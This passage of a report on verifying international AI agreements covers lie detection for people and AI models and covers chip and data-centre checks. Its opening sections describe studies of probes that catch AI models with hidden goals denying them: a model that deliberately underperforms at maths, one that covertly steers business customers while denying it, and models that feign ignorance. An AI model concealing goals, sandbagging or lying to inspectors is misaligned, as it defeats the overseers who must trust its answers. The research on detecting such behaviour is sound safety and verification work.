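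The most encouraging results come from Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*. They collected 163,016 labelled conversations, far more varied than earlier training data, and built probes that read several layers of a model together. They tested the probes on eight models with hidden goals, seven of which came from Cooney and colleagues. The index was between 0.90 and 0.997 on five models, 0.81 and 0.83 on two, and 0.63 on the last. Much of the weakness found earlier therefore seems to have come from the probes rather than a lack of signal. But a much simpler method, comparing the probabilities that the model gave to admitting and denying a lie, did about as well, with a median index of 0.913 against 0.908 for the probe.

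The worst result, an index of 0.63, came from a model trained to underperform at maths. The index rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the model underperforming. An inspector who already has records of suspicious work may therefore learn more from questioning a model than an inspector without such records.

The eighth model steered business customers towards a fictional cloud company but behaved normally with free users. The probe flagged 94 per cent of the model's denials of this goal to business customers, at a false-positive rate of about 2 per cent, but only 2 per cent of the same denials to free users. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model's character for free users may "believe" it has no such goal. If so, a single model could resemble a compartmented project, and an inspector might question it in a role in which it is unaware of the goal.

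Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, studied cases where a model falsely claims not to know something, sometimes in the same words as an honest denial. They compared a model's activations on questions it could answer with those on questions nobody could answer, and used the difference to look for concealed knowledge. This method separated lies from identically worded honest denials on two of four models, narrowly on a third and not on the fourth. They also tested six detectors on several kinds of lie, with each detector set to flag 1 per cent of honest answers. No detector caught more than 47 per cent of the lies on any model.

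### The AI system as a witness

Inspectors can put the same question to 1,000 fresh copies of a model, none with any memory of being asked before, which they can't do with a person. They can also change one detail at a time to see which answers change. Smith and colleagues recommend this kind of experiment for telling whether an answer is a strategy or a reflex. However, the copies are not independent witnesses. One of five employees may refuse to support a false story, but if training has taught a model to deny something, every copy is likely to deny it.

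Scher also notes that monitoring AI systems intensively raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people. The Indian ruling against forced tests, for example, protects a person's choice to stay silent. The company that owns the model could still object to foreign inspectors examining it.

Developers can shape a model's behaviour far more directly than a government can shape a scientist's loyalties. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests designing AI systems that refuse to violate international agreements. It describes this as probably feasible for current systems after a few years of research, but perhaps extremely difficult for future ones. A government that wants to cheat could use the same control to train its model to protect the project.

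A more basic problem is that an ordinary language model does not learn from its work while it is in use, so it retains nothing after a session ends unless the operator saves notes or a transcript and supplies them later. If inspectors ask about earlier work without supplying these records, the model may invent a plausible answer. If they give it the old transcripts, it can explain them, but so could another capable model. Reasoning that the model wrote during the work is usually better evidence than its later answers.

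The model that did the work may also be gone. Developers replace their models often, and a successor would have no memory of the earlier work. Inspectors would need the operator to keep old models, and they would need a digital check that the model they are questioning is the one that did the research.

Even the right model with complete notes can be sincerely wrong. A copy that improved one piece of software may have had no information about what the project would use it for, like the workers at Oak Ridge who didn't know they were enriching uranium for a bomb. Cooney and colleagues point out that a model could also have a harmful goal without being aware enough of it to report it. And inspectors can't question a model in a data centre they haven't found.

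### What its testimony could support

The most useful result would be an admission that named an experiment or file inspectors could check. They would have to check it, because models sometimes make things up.

Denials are weaker evidence. Suppose inspectors think there is a 10 per cent chance that a model did prohibited work, and assume that it would knowingly lie if it had. With the best result from Al Zami and colleagues, a denial flagged as a lie would raise that chance to about 84 per cent, while an unflagged denial would lower it only to about 6 per cent. The 84 per cent figure depends on the false-positive rate staying at 1 per cent with an unfamiliar model. If it were 10 per cent, a flag would raise the chance to only about 34 per cent.

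A flagged answer could therefore justify requesting particular logs or examining one experiment more closely, but not accusing the laboratory. Nor could inspectors certify that a laboratory had complied just because the detector did not flag a model's denial. They would probably do best to obtain the records first and then question the model about specific entries. Participants at the FAR.AI workshop favoured a similar approach for testing detectors, in which researchers ask a model follow-up questions about its motives and apply the detector to those answers.

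## Would a perfect lie detector be enough, and should anyone build one?

Every lie-detection test described so far makes mistakes, whether inspectors use it on people or on AI systems. A perfect lie detector for people would flag every statement that the speaker believed to be false, and nothing else. It would guarantee only that the test registers the lie, which is one of the four conditions for exposing a violation. The chance of exposure still couldn't exceed the chance that inspectors question someone who knows about the violation while there is time to act.

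### A hundred violations

Suppose a ban is violated 100 times. In 40 cases, inspectors never question anyone who was involved. In another 30, they question only people who took part without knowing that the work broke a rule, and in the remaining 30 they question someone who knew. A perfect lie detector would expose at most 30 of the 100 violations. One that caught 80 per cent of liars would expose 24, only six fewer.

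Inspectors would gain more by reaching more people. The table shows the results if they reach 30 or all 40 of the violations they had missed, assuming that half of the newly reached violations involve someone who knows, the same share as among those reached before.

| Test and coverage | Exposed | Missed: nobody involved was questioned | Missed: those questioned didn't know | Missed: the test failed |
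|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% sensitivity, original coverage | 24 | 40 | 30 | 6 |
| Perfect test, original coverage | 30 | 40 | 30 | 0 |
| Perfect test, 30 more violations reached | 45 | 10 | 45 | 0 |
| Perfect test, all violations reached | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 |

The test would also expose some of these violators too late. If 10 of the 30 in the second row had finished their work before inspectors got to them, it would catch only 20 in time.

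The better argument for a perfect test is that it would raise no false alarms. In the earlier example of 50,000 AI researchers, a realistic test wrongly flagged about 8,000. With a perfect test, inspectors could act on a single result. Its greatest benefit would be making it practical to question far more people, even the whole profession.

Even with a perfect lie detector, inspectors would have to ask the right questions. An official who thinks a weapons programme has probably ended may say that it has. Whether that is a lie depends on how sure she has to be, which the detector couldn't settle, so inspectors would have to ask her how sure she is and why. People also understand the same words differently. Orlansky recommended trying out each question beforehand and finding out what people had in mind when they answered yes or no, but he found no evidence that anyone had done this for lie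 detection. Trying out the questions would matter even more with a perfect detector, because they would be the only remaining source of error.

### What leaders could tell each other

Two governments may both be willing to keep a ban, yet break it because each fears the other is cheating. Their leaders can't remove this fear by talking, since a cheat would give the same assurances as an honest leader. Gerard wanted "truth detection" for statesmen for this reason. If both sides trusted a perfect test, a president could use it to show that she had authorised no prohibited work, knew of none and intended to keep the agreement, because she would fail if any of this were a lie.

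A contributor to Edge, a website for essays by scientists and other writers, predicts that reliable lie detection will be much easier to achieve than accurate mind reading. In the same essay, the contributor calls deception perhaps a greater enemy of human cooperation than violence. That claim may be too sweeping for arms control, where governments also break agreements openly when they see an advantage in it. But a perfect test could help when both sides want to comply and mistrust is the only obstacle.

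A leader's statement about the past would be better evidence than a promise. She can sincerely intend to keep an agreement and later change her mind or lose office. *Lie detection is best when it's cheap to cooperate* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes a related point about dictators who want to test their security forces. A guard may sincerely say that he would fire on a crowd and then refuse, because answers to hypothetical questions poorly predict what people do under extreme pressure. A president's promise to stay within the ban during a war scare would have the same weakness. Leaders would have to repeat their statements, perhaps every few months, and focus on what they had already ordered or learned.

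Leaders might volunteer for such tests if refusing put them at a disadvantage. The essay describes how this could happen in elections, where candidates who take a test in public might beat those who don't, until all of them take it. But its author expects leaders to avoid tests fairly easily by making plausible excuses, casting doubt on the test's accuracy and making it a party-political issue. A treaty could make refusal harder by specifying which officials must take the test and when.

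### Down the chain of command

A leader's sincere denial is of little use if she doesn't know what her government is doing. But a leader who has arranged not to know is usually aware that she has done so. Inspectors could ask a president whether she had told anyone to keep information from her, or had avoided asking about a particular agency because she suspected the answer. A perfect test would make it very difficult to use deliberate ignorance to deny responsibility.

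Questioning only the leader would not catch one who was merely indifferent, as Brezhnev may have been about military matters, or one whose subordinates were disobeying her, as Yeltsin's may have been. Inspectors would then have to put the same questions to the people below. If every official has ten direct subordinates, the top four levels of a government contain 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,111 people, about a forty-fifth as many as the 50,000 researchers in the earlier example. They would include the people who approve budgets and assign staff, who are more likely than a randomly chosen researcher to know that a secret project exists.

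Each interview could also help inspectors find the next person to question. They could ask a minister whether the list of her subordinates was complete, and whether she knew of any site or programme missing from her government's declaration. With a perfect test, one knowledgeable official would be enough to show that a declaration was incomplete. *Lie detection is best when it's cheap to cooperate* suggests a similar use in peace agreements, to help ensure that lists of prisoners and declarations of weapons are complete.

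The method fails when nobody in the chain knows of the project. An official who set it up may have retired or died, and her successor may never have heard of it. Inspectors could also question former officials if the treaty allowed it, but they would still miss a small private group with no connection to the government.

Scher wants leaders to declare that taking part in prohibited research is a serious offence even if a superior orders it. A perfect lie detector could make that declaration more believable, because inspectors could ask a leader whether she meant it and ask her subordinates whether anyone had told them to ignore it.

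### Testing everyone

A treaty could go further and require everyone with relevant skills to take the test regularly. This would be manageable for a profession of 50,000 people. If one examiner can test four people a day for 200 days a year, about 63 examiners could test everyone annually.

The testing schedule would matter a great deal. If inspectors tested the whole profession in one short round each year, the round would have only a one-in-five chance of falling within the hidden 73-day training run described earlier. Suppose instead that they spread these yearly tests evenly over the year, and that five people on their list know about the run. Each of the five then has a 20 per cent chance of being tested during the run, and the chance that at least one is tested is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 per cent. With two evenly spaced tests per person each year, that chance rises to 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92 per cent.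 These figures assume that inspectors set each person's test dates independently and don't announce them long in advance.

Such a schedule might also stop some projects before they began. Anyone considering joining would know that an examiner would soon ask about it. People who had turned down an invitation would face the same question, so the organisers would risk exposure every time they tried to recruit somebody. This would be a much stronger deterrent than today's polygraph, which people can hope to pass.

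None of this would help with honest mistakes, such as the forgotten smallpox vials in Maryland. If the deterrent worked, most remaining violations would be mistakes like this, and inspectors who relied on the test alone would find hardly any of them.

The parties would have to accept testing on a larger scale than they ever have, including tests of many people who had done nothing suspicious. Some scientists would probably leave the field, and foreign examiners would regularly question the rest about their work for as long as the ban lasted.

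### Who would trust the device?

The argument so far assumes that both sides know the test is perfect. But a test could be perfect without anyone being able to prove it, and a rival government would have strong reason to doubt the claim.

The most obvious danger is a back door. In James Halperin's novel *The Truth Machine*, an American company builds a lie detector that is 100 per cent accurate. The world comes to depend on it, and anyone who tries to override it faces the death penalty. According to the Dallas Observer's *Nothing But The Truth*, a profile of Halperin, the detector's inventor has reprogrammed the prototype to ignore his own lies, so only he can deceive it. A government that built a detector for a treaty could do the same for its own officials, or rig the device to flag honest officials from a rival state as liars.

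Halperin's readers found another difficulty, according to the Dallas Observer. Scientists would have to certify that the machine worked, and nobody could use the machine to check whether they were lying about that. The parties can avoid relying on the scientists' word by testing the machine with lies they already know about. Each side could have volunteers draw a playing card, tell a randomly chosen half to lie about it, and compare the machine's results with the cards.

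Such trials would show whether the machine worked on volunteers, but tests on 1,000 other people would not reveal a back door that let ten ministers lie undetected. Each side would therefore want to run the same trial on the other's officials. If a minister lied about her card and passed, that would expose the fraud. The parties would also have to examine how the machine worked, because they could not be sure that it would respond to a lie about a weapons laboratory in the same way as to a lie about a card.

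Baker and colleagues face a similar problem with the devices they propose for monitoring AI chips, which they want both sides to vet before use. They note that hardware built specially for security has a poor record. One expert they interviewed described a laboratory that does 90 per cent of its security testing on open-source hardware, partly because it is much easier to study. A lie detector for a treaty would benefit from the same openness. But if it relied on machine learning, publishing the design might not be enough, because nobody can yet predict everything such a program will do by examining its internal numbers.

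Each side could also bring its own device and record the same interview with both. An American official who lied would then have to get past the Chinese device, in which no American had installed a back door. If the Chinese device flagged her and the American one did not, somebody might have tampered with either of them. Both governments would know something was wrong, though not which device was at fault, and inspectors could look for the laboratory she had denied knowing about. This works only if both countries can build a good detector, so most members of a large treaty would have to rely on somebody else's.

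*Lie detection is best when it's cheap to cooperate* predicts that the Chinese government would not trust a detector from an American start-up, and concludes that a detector for a treaty would have to be developed jointly. Lie detectors met similar distrust during the Cold War. Orlansky quotes a senior Soviet judge, L. N. Smirnov, who said in connection with the trial of the American spy-plane pilot Francis Gary Powers that they were repugnant to Soviet legal ideals. Orlansky doubted Smirnov's sincerity. He also thought Soviet scientists were at least as capable as American ones in this field, so neither side could count on understanding the instrument better.

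### Protecting other secrets

A compliant government would still have secrets it was entitled to keep. Officials who knew about a prohibited laboratory might also know where the country's submarines were, which foreign politicians worked for its spies, and how much it would concede in trade talks. A rival's perfect lie detector would endanger all of these secrets. It could also expose a bluff. If a president has threatened to retaliate against any nuclear attack but privately doubts that she would, one truthful answer could weaken her country's deterrent.

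Baker and colleagues suggest limiting interviews to a narrow scope that the parties agree on beforehand. An examiner could ask an official whether she knew of any training run above the treaty's limit outside the declared data centres, but not what her ministry was working on. Agreeing on the wording in advance would not differ much from current practice. Orlansky found in 1962 that polygraph examiners generally went through the exact questions with a person before attaching the instrument.

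The parties would also need to limit the number of questions. Each truthful yes or no can halve the range of possibilities, so 20 well-chosen questions could locate a submarine that might be in any of a million patches of ocean, even though no single answer would reveal much. A short, fixed list of questions would prevent this. The recordings may also be sensitive, particularly if they come from the brain, so the parties might want a device that shows the result and then deletes the data.

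Narrow questions would also make a refusal to answer more informative. The Humanist's *Ahead of the Curve*, a column that asks what would happen if lie detectors worked, points out that a machine cannot force anyone to answer. It adds that American juries are not supposed to hold a defendant's silence against him, while juries in England and Wales may draw conclusions from it. Inspectors could also draw conclusions from a refusal, but how much they could infer would depend on why honest states refuse.

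Suppose inspectors think there is a 10 per cent chance that a state is cheating, and that a cheating state would refuse the test nine times out of ten. If the questions range widely, perhaps half of all compliant states would refuse too, and a refusal would raise the inspectors' estimate only to about 17 per cent. If the questions are so narrow that only 5 per cent of compliant states would refuse, a refusal would raise it to about 67 per cent.

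This protection also limits what inspectors can find, because questions that stay within an agreed scope can't uncover a kind of violation that the negotiators didn't foresee. Orlansky had hoped that inspectors would learn about new kinds of weapon, but a short fixed list of questions would give them little chance of doing so.

### The dispute over building it

People who want to verify limits on AI disagree about whether better lie detection would be good. Scher lists research into it as an option, but cautions that some mechanisms on his list may prove undesirable. Baker and colleagues accept that a more reliable detector could make interviews more robust, but they decline to recommend developing one because of its potential for abuse. They agree about the benefit to inspectors but are unsure how else governments would use the technology.

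In *Don't Build Mindreading*, an essay about Conduit, a company collecting data for what it calls telepathy, Keller warns that a dictator would gain far more from mind-reading technology than friends who enjoy working together, who have little need to know whether one of them is about to defect. A dictatorship can deal with only so many rebels at once, so it is in most danger when many people discover that others share their doubts. A ruler who could detect doubt as it formed could remove people before they found each other.

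Keller also defends lying to a brutal government. Oskar Schindler saved more than 1,000 Jews from the Nazis by deceiving and bribing officials, and he could not have done so if his questioners could have detected his lies. Keller does not think a well-meaning developer could keep such technology to itself, because staff move on and data and suppliers become available to others. If so, work done for a treaty could end up helping a secret police force.

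Keller attacks a technology that is broader than a lie detector, which judges only what a person chooses to say. People facing a lie detector can stay silent where silence is safe, but under a dictatorship it may not be, and then the difference between the two technologies matters much less. Decker also attacks Conduit's project in *No We Should Not Develop Telepathy*. He thinks it would be the greatest help totalitarianism ever had if it worked, but he expects it probably won't.

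Some of Keller's readers replied that the same technology could hold powerful people to account. Voters could find out whether a candidate was hiding something, and prisoners could prove their innocence. The Humanist column proposes random corruption tests for government officials only, and anyone who objected could choose another career.

Other readers doubted that rulers would submit to such tests. A president could cite national security, and a company's chief executive could cite trade secrets. They could also insist on a device that their own people had tuned. Whoever controls the government would usually decide who takes the test, so public control is a weak basis for a policy.

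*Lie detection is best when it's cheap to cooperate* tries to find a way round this. It takes no position on whether anyone should speed up the technology, but argues that much depends on how much cooperation a detector needs from the person it tests. A brain scanner needs a person to come in and keep still, which the powerful can demand of the weak far more easily than the reverse. A program that detects lies in text or video needs no cooperation, so members of the public could run it on a politician's speeches, or on old interviews in which the head of an AI company discussed who should control AI. The essay concludes that if somebody is going to develop lie detectors, the detectors should work remotely and be widely available.

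The same program would let a government monitor its citizens without their knowledge. The essay considers this less serious than it sounds, because modern authoritarian states already have effective ways of preventing revolts. It considers it more dangerous that a dictator could check the loyalty of subordinates. Dictators sometimes appoint mediocre subordinates because capable ones might turn against them, and a detector could let them appoint capable people more safely. But conspirators could also use a detector to check that they could trust each other, which might make a coup easier.

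The case for remote detectors has little to do with treaties. As the essay acknowledges, a treaty can oblige officials to attend a test in person, so inspectors would gain nothing from a device that works without consent. If verification were the only aim, a large, slow machine that tested a few people a day would be safer. A government could not use such a machine to watch a whole population, though it could still use one to purge a few thousand officials.

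Better lie detectors may also help dictators sooner than they help inspectors, because a dictator can tolerate more mistakes. Suppose he tests 10,000 officials, 50 of whom are plotting against him, with the realistic test used earlier, which flags 80 per cent of liars and 16 per cent of truthful people. He catches 40 plotters and wrongly flags 1,592 loyal officials. A ruthless leader might dismiss everyone flagged, whereas an inspectorate that accused 1,592 innocent people would soon lose its mandate. Dictators can already use the polygraph this way, so a better test would mainly save them from losing loyal staff. But they would benefit from each improvement, while inspectors who wanted to screen a profession would have to wait for an almost perfect test.

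An imperfect detector may also change how readily people accuse each other. Von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues built a program that was better than people at spotting lies, and offered it to participants in an experiment with money at stake. Without the program, participants were reluctant to accuse anyone of lying. When it was available, only a minority asked for its prediction, but those who did consistently relied on it when making accusations. If officials behaved the same way, a moderately accurate detector could lead to more false accusations.

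*Lie detection is best when it's cheap to cooperate* gives a reason to start early. If a crisis made governments want an agreement quickly, a detector that both sides had already tested could make it easier to reach one. But no one knows how long a reliable detector would take to build. Halperin once looked into forming a partnership to build a perfect one. After a neuroscientist friend explained the difficulties, he estimated that it would take 25 to 100 years, and wrote the novel instead.

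The case for a large programme to develop lie detectors looks weak if verification is the only purpose. Even a perfect detector would miss violations by people who were never questioned or didn't know they were breaking the ban, and governments could misuse the technology long before it was perfect. Independent trials of existing methods are easier to justify, since they could show that a test doesn't work as well as its sellers claim.

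### Legal limits

Existing laws already restrict some of the uses that worry critics, mainly at work. According to MIT Technology Review, American federal law has barred private employers from giving their staff polygraph tests since 1988. The law exempts sensitive jobs, such as armed guards and pharmaceutical distributors, and allows tests of some employees suspected of theft or fraud. Called the Employee Polygraph Protection Act, it also covers voice stress analysers and similar devices used to judge a person's honesty. It does not apply to government employers, so the CIA can test its own staff.

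*Lie detection is best when it's cheap to cooperate* concludes that AI companies probably could not screen their employees on their own initiative. But the Act lets the federal government test employees of Defense Department contractors for counterintelligence purposes. The essay lists OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic as companies whose staff the government could test under this exception. According to the essay, the aim would probably be to find foreign spies, but officials could also use the tests to drive out whistleblowers or people concerned about safety.

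The Act could be an obstacle to a treaty. It forbids private employers even to suggest that an employee take a lie-detection test, so an AI company that urged its researchers to cooperate with foreign examiners might break the law. Congress would probably have to create a new exception.

Since 2 February 2025, the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act has prohibited AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban could rule out testing a laboratory's staff with a program that looks for stress in their faces or voices. A program that analyses only written text would probably fall outside the ban, because the Act defines emotion recognition as relying on biometric data, such as a person's face or voice.

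The Act does not prohibit polygraphs and similar AI tools for the police or for migration and border authorities, but it classes them as high-risk, so their developers must meet requirements on matters such as data quality, documentation and human oversight. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amending law took effect on 27 July and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for polygraph-like tools and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery.

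The European rules exempt AI systems that serve only military, defence or national security purposes. It is uncertain whether an international inspectorate could use that exemption in a civilian AI laboratory. *The emergence of “truth machines”?* (Oravec, 2022) raises concerns about fairness, bias and mental privacy when employers use AI to detect lies, and the same concerns would apply if inspectors used it. A treaty could address some of them by giving people the right to see their results, to challenge them and to keep their jobs until inspectors had found other evidence.

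## Which physical and digital checks cover what questioning misses?

Even a perfect lie detector can't expose a mistake that nobody has noticed, or a laboratory whose staff never meet the inspectors. Physical evidence doesn't depend on what people know. A nuclear test shakes the ground even if the president doesn't know about it, and a chip uses electricity whatever its operator thinks it is computing. But a physical check needs something large or distinctive enough to measure, and some prohibited work leaves very little to detect.

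### Explosions, particles and surprise visits

An underground explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, whereas in an earthquake two blocks of rock slide past each other. Explosions therefore produce strong compression waves, which arrive first, and relatively weak waves along the surface. Seismologists compare the two to tell a bomb from an earthquake, which gets harder as bombs get smaller. In hard rock, the size of the tremor is roughly:

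magnitude = 4.5 + 0.75 × log₁₀(yield in kilotons)

Reducing a bomb's power to a tenth lowers the magnitude of its tremor by 0.75. Earthquakes become about ten times as common with each one-point drop in magnitude, so seismologists looking for the smaller bomb have to rule out five or six times as many earthquakes.

This problem held up the first attempt at a complete test ban. American, British and Soviet negotiators disagreed about how many times a year inspectors could visit the sites of tremors that nobody could explain from a distance. In December 1962 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered two or three visits a year. The Kennedy administration had been asking for eight to ten, and early in 1963 it came down to seven.

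If there were 110 unexplained tremors a year and ten were secret tests, seven inspections at randomly chosen sites would have about a 50 per cent chance of reaching at least one test, and three would have about a 25 per cent chance. Seismologists could have improved both figures by picking the most suspicious tremors, but the negotiators could not determine by measurement how large a chance was enough. Khrushchev suspected that the inspections were a cover for spying, and Kennedy needed a treaty that two-thirds of the Senate would approve. In August 1963 they avoided the dispute by leaving out underground tests. The treaty prohibited tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from outside the other's territory, so it needed no inspections. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, but negotiators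 did not complete a treaty banning all of them until 1996.

In North Korea, samples and satellite images gave inspectors good evidence, without help from any witness, that what the government had declared about its plutonium was wrong. In 1992 it reported separating about 90 grams once, in 1990. IAEA inspectors took samples at the plant. One form of plutonium decays into americium with a half-life of about 14 years, and separation removes the americium, so the amount that has built up since shows when the separation took place. The samples pointed to several separations over about three years. American satellite images also showed two undeclared sites that looked like stores for nuclear waste. The IAEA asked to inspect both in February 1993. North Korea refused, and a month later it announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The inspectors couldn't establish how much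 plutonium was missing.

Some treaties forbid such refusals. As Scher notes, the Chemical Weapons Convention lets inspectors visit any facility in any member state at short notice if another member demands it, and the inspected state has no right to refuse. No member has ever used this power, so nobody knows how a government with something to hide would respond.

### Counting the chips

Unlike a nuclear test, an AI project produces no shock wave or radioactive particles. It needs chips, data and algorithms, and inspectors can count only the chips. Baker and colleagues divide verification into two tasks, much as the IAEA does. Inspectors have to check that the declared chips are being used as their owner says, and that no large group of chips is undeclared.

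In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips rather than relying on searches for the data centres that house them. Secret data centres may be hard to detect, and developers are getting better at training one model across several sites. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, so inspectors could record each one as it leaves the factory. Owners would report the chips already in use, and inspectors would count them. After that, inspectors would need to know if a chip moved.

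The simplest way is to install cameras and keep visiting, which governments could start immediately if they let inspectors in. A more technical way is for the chip to prove roughly where it is. A server at a known location sends the chip a message, the chip replies using a secret key, and the server times the exchange. No signal travels faster than light, so the time limits the distance:

distance ≤ (speed of light × time for the round trip) / 2

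A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 4 milliseconds is at most 600 km away, so it can't be in Beijing. A slow answer proves much less, because ordinary network delays could also cause it. The method fails if somebody extracts the chip's secret key, and Scher and Thiergart think chips probably need better protection against tampering before the method is used.

The United States may soon require some form of tracking for exported chips to stop smuggling to China. Sputnik's Chinese-language service (2026), a Russian state outlet, reported that the US Justice Department had charged three people in March with illegally sending servers and AI technology worth $2.5 billion to China. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in May 2025, would require exporters to make the location of advanced chips verifiable through inspections, company statements or signals from the chips.

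The chip industry's trade association, to which Nvidia belongs, called these requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The claim rests on Foster's word, because the representatives put nothing in writing and Nvidia did not comment.

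Even excellent tracking can miss enough chips for a covert project. Suppose the world has 10 million advanced AI chips and inspectors can account for 99.9 per cent of them. The other 10,000 may be broken, miscounted or stolen. Fewer than 2 per cent of those would be enough for the hidden cluster of 160 chips described earlier, which could reach the proposed limit of 10²⁴ training operations in about 73 days.

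### Finding an undeclared data centre

If chips have gone missing, someone has to search for the building that houses them. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten methods. Five need no permission from the suspected country: satellite and aerial images, whistleblowers, energy data, customs records and financial records. Three are inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers. The other two rely on chips that automatically report their location or any unauthorised use.

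Customs officers could look for a surge in chip imports that a region's known data centres don't explain. Banks could report unusual purchases, as they already report suspected money laundering. Infrared images are promising because chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, which is hard to hide. How well these checks work depends on the size of the project. The table assumes that a server with eight H100s uses about 10 kilowatts, and leaves out cooling.

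| H100 chips | Power | Comparable user | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10 kW | A home charger for an electric car | 4 years |
| 160 | 200 kW | A supermarket | 73 days |
| 10,000 | 13 MW | About 10,000 American homes | 28 hours |

An intelligence agency would have a good chance of noticing the largest cluster in the table, but Scher calls clusters as small as the first one effectively undetectable. This matters because Barnett found that about half of the algorithmic innovations he studied had needed fewer than eight H100s. The equivalent in total computation is around 10²¹ operations, which is a thousandth of the proposed limit on training and would take eight H100s about a day and a half.

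Physical checks can't enforce a complete ban on AI research. They are more likely to limit what people do with the results, since testing an idea at scale takes far more chips than coming up with it.

### Inside a declared data centre

Inspecting a known data centre is fairly simple once its government agrees. Inspectors count the chips, compare the total with the declaration and check that none have left. They should arrive with little warning. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a self-described non-expert, points out that the bill's March 2026 version mentions only "periodic" audits, which need not be a surprise. The bill also lets the US Commerce Department replace audits entirely with a different method.

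If a data centre carries out prohibited training on 73 days of the year, four visits on random days have a 59 per cent chance of including at least one of those days (1 − 0.8⁴). If the operator knows the dates in advance, the visits may include none.

Even an inspector who arrives on the right day can't see what the chips are computing, because a rack looks much the same whether it is training a prohibited model or answering customers' questions.

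### Checking what the chips compute

One solution is for the operator to record every job the chips run. Inspectors verify as many of the records as they can, then calculate whether the unverified time would be enough for a violation. In a 30-day month, 10,000 chips have 7.2 million chip-hours. An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, or 3.6 × 10¹⁸ an hour. If inspectors verify 98 per cent of the chip-hours, the other 144,000 would allow about 5 × 10²³ operations, half the proposed limit. If they verify 95 per cent, the rest would allow 1.3 × 10²⁴, which is over the limit. Even at 98 per cent, the unverified time from two months would be just enough for a violation.

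Inspectors can verify a record by rerunning part of the job and checking whether the result matches. They don't have to rerun much of it. If 1 per cent of the recorded segments are false, rerunning 300 at random gives a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). Choosing where to do this is harder, because the operator won't want to hand over its model and code, and inspectors can't rely on the operator's own computers.

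Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, propose a neutral data centre that the parties would build and guard together. It would work like this:

1. While a job runs, hardware that both sides have inspected calculates a short string of characters from the code and data. Nobody can reconstruct the data from the string, but any change to the data would produce a different string.
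2. The operator later sends the code and data to the neutral data centre in encrypted form.
3. Computers there calculate the string again. If the two match, the operator has sent the real material.
4. The computers run the inspectors' tests on it and release only the results.

The inspectors can keep their tests secret as well, so that the operator can't prepare for them.

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, three of them technical. Security features in the chips could log the chips' activity, network taps could record the data passing between chips, and sensors such as power meters could show whether the declared jobs account for the work the chips actually did. The other three layers are whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence.

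Harack and colleagues see more promise in separate devices than in new features on advanced chips. These chips are so complex that a rival can't examine a chip's whole structure without destroying it, and new chips would take years to replace the old ones. A network device can be simpler, and the parties could make it together in an older factory. Some chips already let two parties run an agreed program without seeing each other's data, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that such chips are secure enough against a well-funded state.

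They are more hopeful about a cruder method, limiting the connections between chips. Inspectors might allow groups of 128 chips with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside. The slow links could carry answers to users, which are mostly text. But training one model across many groups requires the chips to keep exchanging gradients, the numbers that determine how the model adjusts. For a model with 100 billion adjustable values, at two bytes each, each exchange is about 200 gigabytes. Inspectors would need to examine the hardware but not the code.

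### What is ready

The three reports broadly agree that governments could begin with inspections and human sources, and that most of the digital checks need more work, but they differ on how much. Scher and Thiergart wrote in November 2024 that the vast majority of the methods they studied needed years of research, though they thought engineers could design and test one kind of add-on device in less than two years. Harack and colleagues think that separate devices might take as little as several months of focused effort, but say nobody knows how much installing them at scale would cost or how difficult it would be. They conclude that rules on what data centres compute are not verifiable today but would be after five years of serious work. Baker and colleagues expect that a cheat could get round the technical layers until researchers solve a long list of problems.

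| Check | Readiness | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images, energy, customs and financial records | Available now | Small clusters escape notice |
| Counting chips in declared data centres | Available now, if the state gives access | Doesn't show what the chips compute |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Available now | Need someone who knows and will talk |
| Location signals from chips | Disputed | Need chips that resist tampering |
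| Limits on connections between chips | Minor changes to existing technology | Better methods of distributed training could weaken them |
| Network taps and power sensors | Months to years | Untested against a determined state |
| New security features in chips | Years | Rivals can't fully inspect the chips |

Money could shorten these times, but so far nobody has had much reason to build devices for a treaty that doesn't exist. Baker and colleagues suggest pilot projects with companies and contests in which experts try to break the devices. Without this work, governments that suddenly wanted an agreement would have to rely mainly on the checks in the first three rows of the table.

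### What inspectors might learn

A state that complies with a ban may still refuse these checks because they could make it easier to attack. An inspector who counts missiles at a base, for instance, also learns where they are. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that this is the main reason arms control is so rare. Inspections have to show that a state is complying without making it easier to attack. If one side needs more access than the other can safely give, they can't reach an agreement, even if both would be better off with one. Coe and Vaynman find this pattern in the Cold War, in the arms races between the world wars and in Iraq after 1991.

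With AI, the risk is partly theft, because the numbers that define a trained model fit on ordinary storage devices and an inspector who copied them would have the whole product. Armies and intelligence agencies also use AI for secret work, sometimes perhaps on the same chips that inspectors want to monitor. The neutral data centre is meant to protect these secrets by having computers process the secret data and release only a verdict. Harack and colleagues also advise governments to keep AI data centres away from sensitive military equipment, so that inspecting one doesn't expose the other.

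These measures help less with weapons that contain AI. Harack and colleagues expect detailed rules for such weapons to remain very hard to verify even after five years of effort, because no army wants a rival to examine how its weapons make decisions.

### Secret data centres

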